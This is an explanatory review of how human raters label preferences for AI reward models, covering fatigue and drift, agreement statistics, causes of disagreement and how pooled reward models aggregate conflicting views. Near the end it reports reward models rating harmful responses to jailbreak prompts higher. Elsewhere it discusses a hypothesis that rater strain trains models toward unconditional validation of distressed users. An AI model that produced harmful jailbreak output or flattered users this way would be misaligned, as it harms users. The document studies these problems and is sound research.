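The largest study of long-term labelling, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), found very little decline in workers' accuracy. It analysed about nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. It focused on workers who had completed at least 100 tasks of one kind, and compared their accuracy when they started and when they stopped.

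| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of an image | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers about images | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking other workers' questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The workers also got faster, taking 4.5 seconds to check an answer at first and less than 3.4 seconds later. About 7% of those describing images, and 2% of those writing questions, came to rely on phrases that would fit almost any picture. Their descriptions were still correct, so an accuracy score wouldn't reveal the shortcut. A rater who writes short explanations for preference labels could do the same.

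These results are good evidence against a lasting decline in accuracy, but they don't rule out fatigue within a session. Hata and colleagues measured time as a percentage of each worker's total output, and the median worker describing images had done about 23 hours of work. Each stretch of that output would normally include the beginnings and ends of several sessions. If a worker's accuracy fell every afternoon and recovered every morning, their long-term average would be flat.

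The workers could also stop whenever they liked, and Hata and colleagues think many took a break or changed tasks when they were tired. Breaks may not protect them completely, since earlier research that the paper cites found that people misjudge how much rest they need and return before they have recovered. Employees on fixed shifts have less freedom to rest, so a labelling company's staff might not show the same stability.

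In a second experiment, Hata and colleagues tested whether workers were doing only the minimum to get paid. They randomly assigned 1,134 workers to a checking task that required either 70% or 96% accuracy on questions with known answers, and showed only some of them their current score. Average accuracy stayed between 93% and 95% in all four groups. Of the 267 workers who had to reach 96% and could see their score, 200 stopped after falling below the requirement instead of improving.

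A simple test of new raters is useful because the workers' accuracy hardly changed over time. For people who wrote questions about images, average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy over the last tenth of their work with an error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points when everyone was assumed to be average.

It also helps that the tasks had fairly clear answers. Hata and colleagues judged accuracy by the majority vote of other workers, which can't detect drift if everyone drifts together. To check for this, they had new workers judge 15,000 of the items again six months later, and 99.3% of the majority verdicts were the same. People's idea of a helpful answer might change more in six months than their idea of whether a zebra has stripes.

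### Drift among examiners

Examination boards have studied changes in raters' standards for much longer than AI developers have. Park's review includes a study of essays and oral examinations in which raters' severity changed between two of three grading periods. In another study it covers, both expert and non-expert judges of dramatic performances changed in severity over a month. In a large school assessment, severity differed on each of seven marking days.

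Raters' standards can also change within a single session. *The effect of differential rater function over time (DRIFT)* (2009) reports a systematic change in ratings during a clinical examination in which students move between stations. The change remained when the first two stations were excluded, so a short warm-up period is unlikely to explain it. According to the paper, further work is needed to confirm the finding.

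One remedy is to measure how harsh each examiner is and adjust their scores. *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework* (Harik, Clauser and colleagues, 2009) tested how long such an adjustment remains useful, using four components of a clinical skills examination for doctors in the United States. Estimates of harshness made at one time became much less useful over the following months, and in some cases adjusting the scores eventually did more harm than good.

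A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose severity varies between examiners with variance *s*², and an examiner's severity now has a correlation of *r* with their severity when the board measured it. Without an adjustment, the error variance from severity is *s*². Subtracting the old estimate changes it to

$$2(1-r)s^2$$

With a correlation of 0.9, the adjustment removes 80% of this error. At 0.5 it removes none, and at 0.3 it increases the error by 40%. Multiplying the old estimate by *r* before subtracting it would be safer, because the error variance would then be (1 − *r*²)*s*², which is never more than *s*². But the board would have to know how quickly *r* falls, which requires measuring the same examiners more than once.

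Even so, drift may have little effect on students' results. Measurement Incorporated, a test-scoring company, summarises a study in which its researchers Corey Palermo, Michael Bunch and Kirk Ridge compared raters' marks with expert marks on a set of benchmark answers. The study followed a large school assessment in several American states from 2016 to 2018. Marking was fairly stable in mathematics and became slightly harsher for short answers in English. For essays, it became a little harsher on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect on a student's final score was less than one point, on scales between 432 and 582 points wide.

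The changes for essays went in opposite directions, so they would partly cancel when the marks were added up, but a reward model doesn't add up separate marks for different qualities in a fixed way. The benchmark answers also gave the organisers a fixed standard for checking raters, whereas a developer who collects preference labels usually has no comparable set of expert verdicts.

Park's simulations suggest that the kind of change matters more than its size. Changes in severity hardly affected whether essays ended up in the right category, while changes in discrimination mattered more. Shared strictness was far worse in the table of tired and strict raters because a majority vote treats a strict rater's rejection like anyone else's, whereas Park's model estimates each rater's criteria and takes them into account when it classifies the essays.

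A strict rater's scores still contain information about which essays are better, and a model that accounts for the rater's severity can recover it. When a rater can no longer tell good essays from bad ones, no adjustment can recover that information. Ruth's change is harder to correct than a change in severity because it alters how she would rank the responses, which a single severity number can't describe.

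### Falling agreement among three Setswana speakers

Preference labelling projects are less like a national examination than like the project in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026). Three students who speak Setswana, a language of southern Africa, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After training, they worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets each, and the software recorded the time of every label.

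Agreement dropped from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. This version of kappa assumes that people choosing at random would use all five labels equally often, so two raters gave the same label about 94% of the time at first and 68% at the end. The steepest fall was between the fourth and fifth batches, from 0.82 to 0.64. Over the whole project kappa was 0.76, which researchers conventionally call excellent, so anyone who saw only that figure would have missed the decline.

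The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three raters had labelled a tweet.

| Time between the first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at about the same time have similar energy levels and similar ideas about borderline cases. They recommend that all raters work during the same short periods, and expect that raters would agree much more on the same tweets with better scheduling.

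The counts in the table suggest another possibility, that the raters may have gone through the tweets side by side, in which case they probably talked. Suppose two people start together, and one takes 15 seconds per tweet and the other 16. After 60 tweets they are a minute apart. For three people to stay within a minute of one another on 901 tweets, they would have to keep returning to the same point. If they had only worked on the same afternoons, the gap between them should have been between one minute and an hour on many more tweets, but it was on only 120.

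Abdulmumin and colleagues state that the raters worked independently and couldn't see one another's labels. The software could hide the labels, but it couldn't stop raters from discussing them. The pattern of agreement also fits consultation better than shared energy levels. Kappa falls from 0.98 to 0.80 once the gap exceeds a minute and then stays there for gaps of up to a day, although people's energy surely changes between morning and evening.

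If the raters did consult, the near-perfect agreement is misleading, because three labels from one conversation are closer to one independent label than to three. Without those 901 tweets, the overall kappa would be about 0.68. Part of the decline in agreement over the project might then come from the raters working together less, even if they labeled as carefully as before.

The difference between 0.80 and 0.65 is also hard to interpret because tweets with long gaps between the first and last label come mostly from late batches, when the raters may have been tired, bored or busy. The average gap was less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the seventh. Abdulmumin and colleagues note that the fifth batch coincided with assignment deadlines and tests, and that the seventh overlapped with preparation for the end of the semester. Comparing short and long gaps within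 the same batch would help separate the effect of the gap from other changes between batches.

They also looked for raters working on autopilot, by measuring how many times in a row a rater gave the same label. The average run grew from between 1.4 and 1.5 labels during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches, mainly for two of the raters. However, if labels occur in random order with shares *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, the expected average run is

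$$\frac{1}{1-\sum_k q_k^2}$$

For the mix of labels in the finished dataset, the expected average run of identical labels is about 1.6. A rater who called 55% of tweets neutral, 35% negative and 10% positive would have average runs of almost 1.8, even while reading each tweet carefully. Longer runs could mean that two raters had moved the boundary between neutral and negative, which would be drift. Most of the disagreements were about that boundary.

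The median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to less than nine in the sixth batch, but most of the increase in speed came early, while agreement was still high. Raters had spent no less time on the tweets they disagreed about than on the others. A supervisor who flagged fast workers in this project would mostly have flagged people who had become quicker with practice.

Agreement between raters can't show whether anyone's labels had become worse, or whose. If the study had mixed some late tweets into the early batches and had the raters label some early tweets again at the end, it could have distinguished a change in the raters from a change in the tweets.

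### The cost of a changing target

The query bounds described earlier assume a fixed target. The harm from drift depends on whether the developer wants to keep the old standard or follow the new one.

If the original standard is the right one, drift is a deviation from it, and in Shi and colleagues' bound the total deviation adds directly to the regret. Suppose a rater's choice probabilities move steadily from the right values to ten percentage points away over 10,000 rounds. The deviation averages 0.05 per round and totals 500, while the unavoidable loss from random errors is about 100.

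But Ruth was probably right to change her mind about confident answers with invented sources. In that case the developer wants to follow her, and old labels are a problem because they record an opinion she no longer holds. A simple approach is to use only the latest *w* labels. Let *V* be the total change in her choice probabilities over *K* rounds, with one label per round, and suppose the change is gradual. Ignoring constants, the error in the current estimate is about

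$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{w}}+\frac{wV}{K}$$

The first part is random error, which shrinks as the developer uses more labels. The second is the error from relying on outdated labels, which grows with their age. The two are equal when *w* is (*K*/*V*)^(2/3). If the loss in each round is proportional to the error, the total regret is about

$$K^{2/3}V^{1/3}$$

Theorists have proved that regret must grow at this rate in the basic version of the problem, where a learner repeatedly chooses among a few options whose rewards change gradually. With 10,000 rounds and a total change of 1, which could be ten shifts of ten percentage points, the best window is about 460 labels and the regret is also about 460. If the target were fixed, the regret would be about 100. Eight times as much change only doubles the regret.

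The length of the project matters more. With a fixed target, the average loss per round keeps shrinking as labels accumulate. If the target moves at a constant speed, *V* grows in proportion to *K*, and the average loss stops shrinking. The developer can still reduce the loss by collecting more labels in each round. With *M* independent raters and a change of *v* per round, the error is about (*v*/*M*)^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many raters, compared with four times as many for a fixed target.

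Sudden changes cause less regret if somebody notices them. A learner that starts again after each of *S* evenly spaced changes has a regret of about √((*S* + 1)*K*). For a single change like Ruth's, that is about 140 instead of 100. The developer only has to discard the labels from Ruth's first week or give them less weight. Detecting the change also takes labels, and it takes more if the change affects only a few kinds of response.

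These formulas also give a reason to collect labels quickly, because they depend on the amount of drift between rounds. Google DeepMind's algorithm needs 300 or more rounds for 20,000 labels, and those rounds would be less exposed to drift in a two-week project than in a year-long one. But longer shifts to meet a two-week deadline could tire the raters.

### Tracking a rater's reliability

Instead of choosing a window in advance, a system can try to estimate how reliable a rater is at each moment. Mou and colleagues do this for *learning to defer*, in which a model either answers a question itself or passes it to a human expert. The ideal rule at time *t* is to ask the expert whenever

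$$P_t(\text{expert is right}\mid x)\ \ge\ \max_y P(y\mid x)$$

Here *x* is the question, and the right-hand side is the probability of the most likely answer. Standard methods use the expert's average reliability, so they drop the subscript *t*.

Mou and colleagues' main version uses a recurrent neural network, which keeps a summary of earlier steps and updates it at each new one. The network receives the current image and a record of whether the expert's last known answer was correct. The experiment used simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three people in CIFAR-10H. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system, including the answers the model supplied itself.

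| CIFAR-10H rater | Ignoring time | Tracking with feedback | Tracking without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 454 (sharp fall late in the session) | 90.4% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| 1004 (brief lapse) | 91.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| 54 (gradual changes) | 93.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

Almost all of the improvement remained when the network received no information about whether the expert had been right. It had been trained on the expert's pattern, so it could already predict at which point in the sequence accuracy would fall. This is useful if a rater always gets tired after an hour, but much less so for a brief lapse, which is unlikely to come at the same point in the next session.

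Mou and colleagues replayed the three people's real answers and found improvements of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although the last could easily be chance. They had estimated the patterns from these same answers, so the replay doesn't show whether the patterns would recur on another day. The three people were also among the 18 with the largest falls, and for most of the 2,571 raters there would be little to track.

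Feedback became more useful when the expert changed unexpectedly. In a test with an extra 15-point drop in accuracy, feedback added 0.58 percentage points for the first rater. But Mou and colleagues point out that a system that has stopped consulting an expert gets no more feedback, so it can't detect that the expert has recovered. Occasionally consulting the expert anyway would solve this.

Other models build in more assumptions about fatigue. Mou and colleagues describe work by Zheng Zhang and colleagues in which an expert's accuracy depends on how much work they have done, rising as they warm up and then falling as they tire. A model like this needs less data because it has only a few numbers to estimate, but it would poorly fit the rater with the brief lapse. Park took a simpler approach to real examinations, estimating each rater's severity and discrimination separately for each month.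 This can reveal any pattern of change from month to month, as long as every rater marks enough essays each month.

The main difficulty with preference labels is finding any feedback. An image of a truck has a correct label, but there may be no correct answer to which of two polite replies is better. The system could use agreement with other raters, but this would miss any drift that they all share. It could also compare new labels with the predictions of an existing reward model. But a reward model trained on the team's labels from the first week would make Ruth look less reliable in the second week, just after she had learned something important.

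### Preference labels for language models

Most of this evidence comes from factual image labels, medical images and examinations. Some of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees blamed fatigue for labelling errors, but their accounts don't show how large the effect is when people compare chatbot responses. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) acknowledges that there is little direct evidence. Public reports of psychological strain come mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers repeatedly see violent or abusive material, often with high quotas and little support.

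Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that this strain could change raters' preferences as well as make raters less careful. A distressed rater might favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval over those that move on to practical advice. The strain could come from upsetting prompts in the preference task itself or carry over from safety labelling that workers do for the same company.

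They describe the effect with a simple formula. If a fraction *f* of the labels comes from raters in this state, and the state changes the probability of choosing a response by δ, the probability in the combined data is

$$\bar p = p_0+f\delta$$

where *p*₀ is the probability without the effect. With *f* at 0.2 and δ at 0.15, a choice that would have been evenly split becomes 53% to 47%. More labels won't bring it back to 50%.

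In a Bradley–Terry reward model, a probability of 53% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.12. Training the language model can then enlarge the effect. In the ideal case, the odds of the favoured response increase by a factor of

$$e^{0.12/\lambda}$$

where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. The factor is 1.13 if λ is 1, and 3.3 if λ is 0.1. So a preference that is barely visible in the labels could become an obvious habit in the finished model, if the penalty is weak and nothing else in the training counteracts it.

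Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make clear that all of these inputs are hypothetical. Their example of 1,000 raters is also hypothetical. The raters work in groups of 200 and give one label each, and together they provide as much information as about 48 independent raters. This assumes a correlation of 0.1 within each group, which nobody has measured for preference labelling. Such a correlation would make the three-point shift harder to measure but wouldn't cause it.

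Four of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's five predictions concern the behaviour of finished models. For example, they expect affected models to give more validation and less redirection when users are in distress, while answering neutral questions normally. A positive result would be hard to interpret, because a company might deliberately train its model to be comforting in a crisis. They list intentional design among several alternative explanations.

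Their remaining prediction, that a rater's preference for unconditionally validating responses will increase with the amount of upsetting material they have seen, is a better test of the idea. Checking it requires companies' records of who labelled what and when. Even with those records, raters who see more upsetting material may differ from the others in other ways. An experiment could avoid this problem by randomly assigning raters upsetting or neutral prompts, then asking them all to judge the same pairs of responses.

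Algorithms that choose their own queries tend to avoid easy comparisons, and a day of close decisions may well tire raters more than a day that includes some obvious ones. Mou and colleagues note that the effects of fatigue may depend on the difficulty of the case, although their simulated experts tire equally on every image. None of the studies of raters described here used queries that an algorithm had selected for difficulty or usefulness, so they can't show how much such fatigue would reduce the theoretical saving.

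Harder queries could also drive raters away. In Hata and colleagues' experiment, people left when they could see they were failing to meet the required accuracy. If a company scores its raters by how often they agree with each other, close comparisons will lower everyone's score, and careful people may conclude they are bad at the job.

Selecting queries in this way also makes fatigue harder to detect. Suppose the typical reward gap between the responses in a query falls from 2 to 0.5 during a project because the algorithm has already learned the easy cases. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the raters' accuracy would fall from 88% to 62% even if they stayed equally alert. A tracking system that ignored query difficulty would record this drop as fatigue and give the raters' labels less weight just when they were most informative. Including some randomly chosen queries throughout the project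 would help, because their difficulty would depend much less on what the algorithm had already learned.

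## Disagreement among raters

Raters who are rested, careful and consistent can still disagree. The usual agreement statistics combine these lasting differences with random errors, so a developer has to separate the two to know what more labels will achieve.

### How often raters agree

In early work on training with human feedback, two people chose the same response 73% to 77% of the time for summaries and 63% of the time for helpfulness and harmlessness, according to figures cited in *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026). With chance agreement at 50%, these rates correspond to kappas of about 0.5 and 0.26. If every disagreement came from an independent slip, the formula that converts test–retest agreement into accuracy would apply here too, and 63% agreement would mean that each label was right about 75% of the time.

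Newer figures are similar. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people working without AI tools matched earlier human labels on 81% of uncontroversial preferences and 76% of potentially controversial ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found kappas of 0.27 and 0.39 in two datasets of AI responses, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

Broukhim and colleagues also ran their own study, in which 94 people used a scale from 1 to 100 to score pairs of chatbot responses to 100 prompts. Some read the responses and others heard them in a synthetic voice, and about nine people in each group scored each response. The intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. For the raters' average score, it was 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio.

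Both sets of figures can be true because averaging nine raters cuts the variance from severity, taste and slips, which is 76% of the total for text, to a ninth:

$$\frac{0.24}{0.24+0.76/9}\approx 0.74$$

A group figure of 0.74 therefore means that another nine similar people would produce a fairly similar average, even if people within each group disagree. If 60% of people score a response 80 and 40% score it 20, the average of a large group will reliably be close to 56, a score that nobody gave. Shared habits also raise the figure, and longer responses got higher scores in both formats.

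The group averages were also less decisive than they look. Text and audio raters preferred the same response on only 53 of the 100 prompts, close to chance. This may be because hearing a response changes what people like about it, but nine raters may also be too few to settle which of two similar answers to a prompt is better. The intraclass correlation doesn't rule this out, because it covers all 200 responses and some of the variance attributed to responses may come from the prompts. Comparing two separate groups of text raters would show how much of the mismatch is due to the format.

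*Whose Gold?* (2026) finds that different pools of raters disagree widely about individual items, although this disagreement may not show up in a leaderboard of only a few systems.

### Comparisons and scores

Comparisons remove differences in how severely raters score, so they should produce more agreement than scores. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the cleanest test because the same experts judged the same items both ways. Fifteen experts in Chinese painting, five for each of three categories, scored 50 paintings per category from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique. They also compared about half of all possible pairs.

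The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking and measured agreement with *Kendall's W*, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. With five experts, these values correspond to average correlations of about 0.74 and 0.62 between two experts' rankings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, with the largest gains on the more subjective qualities.

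An expert gave each painting one score per quality but compared it with about 24 others, so some of the advantage of comparisons could have come from averaging out mistakes. Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgements. They still needed scores to measure how good the paintings were, because a ranking doesn't show whether the best painting is excellent or merely better than the rest.

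Evidence from language tasks is mixed on whether raters agree more on preferences than on scores. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which preferences varied less between raters than scores did, and another that found the two about equally reliable. Of the two datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied, the one based on scores had the higher kappa, but the datasets also differed in raters, prompts and instructions.

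### Why raters disagree

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement in language data, groups the causes into the data, the task and the raters, and warns that they interact. An ambiguous sentence may produce random answers in one group of people and a consistent misreading in another. Each cause should still leave its own pattern if the developer collects enough information:

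| Cause | If the same rater answers again | If instructions or requests become clearer | Where it shows up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips and careless reading | Answers often change | Little effect | Even on easy pairs |
| Different readings of "helpful" | Answers mostly stay the same | Disagreement falls | Across many of a rater's labels |
| Different values or tastes | Answers mostly stay the same | Disagreement remains | Across many labels, sometimes by social group |
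| Near-ties | Answers often change | Disagreement remains | On particular pairs, where many raters would choose "no preference" |
| Unclear requests | Depends on whether raters settle on one reading | Disagreement falls | On pairs that answer different readings of the request |

Most preference datasets contain no repeats, so researchers have had to infer the causes of disagreement from the responses. Zhang and colleagues did this for MultiPref (10,000 pairs, four raters per pair) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs, three to five raters per pair). They used individual labels, including those for high-disagreement pairs that the public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out.

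They called a pair diverging if raters chose different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it. The researchers developed a list of ten causes from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset, and three of them then tested it on 50 new pairs from each. The three agreed moderately on the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

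| Cause of divergence | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety refusals | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
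| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement among raters comes from individual preferences rather than rater error. In one example from the MultiPref dataset, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other was 53, and people could reasonably prefer either.

The table can't establish that, because none of its ten causes is rater carelessness. The last row covers mistakes in the responses, which raters may miss or weigh differently. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a researcher looking for a sensible reason for a disagreement will usually find one, even if a rater just clicked the wrong button. The number of diverging pairs doesn't rule out slips either. Ignoring ties, four raters with identical preferences who each slipped on 12% of pairs would split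 on 40% of them. The pairs with strong preferences on both sides are better evidence of real differences, because small slips between similar responses wouldn't usually produce them.

Another approach is to check whether disagreement clusters on particular items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares AI labels with those of human coders in 14 studies. The AI models agreed with a given coder much less often on texts that had divided the other coders, and they also disagreed more with one another. The paper attributes much of this to ambiguity in the texts or the instructions. That is plausible, but difficult texts with one right answer would produce the same pattern.

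Records of how raters read can also help interpret their disagreement. De Langis and colleagues had 300 people compare responses whose text was blurred except near the mouse pointer, with three people judging each of 1,000 pairs. Raters reread some of the text in 54% of trials, and agreement was higher in those trials. Agreement was lower when reading times were long. Rereading may be a sign of care, and slow reading a sign of a close decision, though the study can't show that either affects agreement. Raters also tended to skip the ends of responses, where they would miss any mistakes.

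### Two populations with identical labels

Differences in preference and rater errors are hard to separate because they can produce the same pattern of labels. For example, a developer might ask many people which of two responses, A or B, is better. In one population, 60% firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B. In another, everyone prefers A but chooses B by mistake 40% of the time. Labels from either population favour A 60% of the time, and two different raters agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%.

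The table adds a population in which 20% firmly prefer A and everyone else has no preference and picks at random.

| Population | Labels for A | Two different raters agree | Same rater repeats an answer | Raters who would choose "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly split | 60% | 52% | 100% | 0% |
| Shared preference with errors | 60% | 52% | 52% | 0% |
| Mostly indifferent | 60% | 52% | 60% | 80% |

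Hiring more people to answer the question once can't separate these populations. In all three, each new rater chooses A with probability 0.6, independently of everyone else. Any particular sequence of *n* labels with *k* votes for A therefore has the same probability in each population:

$$0.6^k \times 0.4^{\,n-k}$$

A statistical test can distinguish two explanations only if some data are more likely under one than the other. Here no such data exist, however many labels the developer buys. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves this for anonymous binary labels in general. If two populations produce every set of labels with the same probability, any method for telling them apart must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

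Repeated questions solve part of the problem. Saravanan and colleagues show that

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here *D* is the probability that two answers conflict, whether they come from two different raters or from the same rater asked twice. If a vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1, τ is the variance of raters' long-run average votes, so it measures lasting disagreement. The gap between the two probabilities is 48 percentage points in the firmly split population, 8 points in the mostly indifferent one, and zero when everyone shares a preference but makes errors.

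In the study of the phrase "rather than", the two raters disagreed on 26% of items in the main set and contradicted themselves on an average of 20% of repeats. The 6-point gap means that about a quarter of their disagreement was lasting, although two people and a few dozen repeats are too few for a precise estimate.

Lasting disagreement can come from repeated mistakes as well as from differences in values. If 40% of raters misread a date in response A and would misread it again next week, their repeated ratings would make them look like they firmly prefer B. Saravanan and colleagues make a similar qualification, and they also show that you can't tell from repeated ratings how many raters had no preference. Counting those raters requires an interface that lets people say they have no preference.

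Asking each person to compare more than one pair can also help. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, theorists have shown that two comparisons per person are enough, under fairly mild conditions, to distinguish universal indifference from an even split between strong opposing preferences, while one is not. The developer must record which labels came from the same person. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) shows that, in a standard model of choice, asking people to pick the best of three responses can reveal whether those who like one response also tend to like another, which pairwise comparisons can't.

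### What a pooled reward model learns

A standard reward model has no input identifying who gave each label, so it would fit the same reward gap between A and B, ln(0.6/0.4) or about 0.41, to all three populations.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is one example, and the date or the instructions could be others. The paper proves that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled labels ranks responses by *Borda count*, the average probability that people choose a response over the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited labels, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a model that can give each response any reward.

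Halpern and colleagues prove that the learned rewards rank responses in the same order as their average win rates in the labels. Training ends when no small change to a response's reward would improve the fit. At that point, the response's average predicted win rate equals its average win rate in the labels. A higher reward always means a higher average predicted win rate, so the two rankings must match.

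Suppose the developer adds a third response, C, and the firmly split population ranks all three without mistakes. The 60% who prefer A rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Chosen over A | Chosen over B | Chosen over C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A pooled reward model ranks response B first, although 60% of people consider response A the best. The best-fitting rewards put B about 0.31 above A, so the model predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, when only 40% would. More labels would make this estimate more precise, but it would still be 58%.

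B might be a good choice because it is everyone's first or second preference, and Halpern and colleagues note that Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones. But the developer never chose this rule, and the winner depends on which responses are compared. Without C, A would win. Near-copies of a response can also change the rewards, and language models produce many of them.

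If the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before training, the model ranks responses by how many pairs each one wins, which is known as the Copeland rule. This puts A first, so two routine ways of preparing the same labels lead to different winners.

Neither rule accounts for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. If 80% of users lose one point of value from the information and 20% gain 20 points, including it adds an average of 3.2 points per user. But 80% of labels mark the answer without it as better, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

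Borda count gives the same order as average value when the variation between people follows the same distribution for every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when the distribution differs between responses, no method can always recover the order by average value from this kind of data, even with unlimited comparisons.

This remains true if people choose according to their own Bradley–Terry models, and so make more mistakes when they care less. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, analyse that case with values between 0 and 1. Suppose a person chooses their preferred response 99.3% of the time when the two responses' values differ by 1. If 20% of people value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 80% value A at 0 and B at 0.1, the votes split almost evenly, yet A's average value is 2.5 times B's. Strong preferences count for too little because a choice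 probability can't rise above 100%.

Gölz and colleagues prove that, at this level of consistency, any method using one comparison per person can produce an average value about 2.5 times lower than the best possible. For pooled reward models, they put the worst case at no more than 6.4 times lower. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) reduces that limit to about 5.1 in a related model where each person gives a full ranking. Both limits leave out the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point, and including it can make the worst case much worse. The worst cases are constructed examples, so typical losses could be far smaller.

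Asking a person the same question repeatedly can recover some of the missing information, since people who care more answer more consistently in this model. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that the number of repeats needed for each person and task grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average value between two AI models. Halving Δ therefore adds a fixed number of repeats, although it requires about four times as many people. An Arena dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and those votes weren't repeats of one question. The theorem also requires a person's repeated answers to be independent, which is unlikely if they remember their earlier answers.

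Real models can't give every response its own reward. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model restricted to a weighted sum of features can rank one response above another even when every rater prefers the second. This can happen when the weights that best fit all the other comparisons get the unanimous one wrong.

### Reducing disagreement and keeping it

Treating disagreement as noise makes sense when there is a right answer. Developers can then take a majority vote, have raters discuss difficult cases, or drop items they disagree on. If every rater prefers A but mistakenly picks B 40% of the time, a majority of 25 raters will choose A about 85% of the time, and a larger group will do so more often. *Skywork-Reward-V2* suggests that careful checking can remove much of the disagreement. A process that combined AI models, human curation and retrieved examples matched the original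 human labels on 93% of objective preferences and 84% of subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for people working alone. Some of the improvement may have come from the process copying the original raters' habits.

In the firmly split population, the same vote would discard the views of 40% of people. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend treating disagreement according to the task. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one answer, so disagreement is error. Classifying images has clear rules but some ambiguous cases. Identifying sexist language depends on people's experience and beliefs, so disagreement is information that developers should keep. Kraus and Kroll add that raters also make ordinary mistakes on subjective tasks, which developers should reduce with short tasks, training and pilot studies.

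They also warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, once wrote detailed rules for classifying violence on television. The raters agreed well, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

Preference labelling mixes judgements of fact and taste. A response may contain a false date, which is an error whoever reads it, and also be too long for some readers but not for others. Liu and colleagues argue that statisticians should first decide what to estimate: the average preference, the preference of a particular group, each person's own preference, or a compromise that is robust to their differences. A chatbot can adapt the length of its responses to each user, so there is no need to average users' tastes. A rule on dangerous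 requests usually has to be the same for everyone, so somebody has to decide whose view prevails.

Ignoring disagreement among raters can make a reward model overconfident. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one response about as strongly on pairs where raters disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. Training on every individual label instead of the majority vote didn't fix this.

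Siththaranjan and colleagues studied reward models trained on Anthropic's early preference data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A model trained on the pooled labels has no information about which criterion each rater used. The researchers gave the models pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. A model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful response higher 4% of the time, one trained only on helpfulness labels 52%, and one trained on both 25%.

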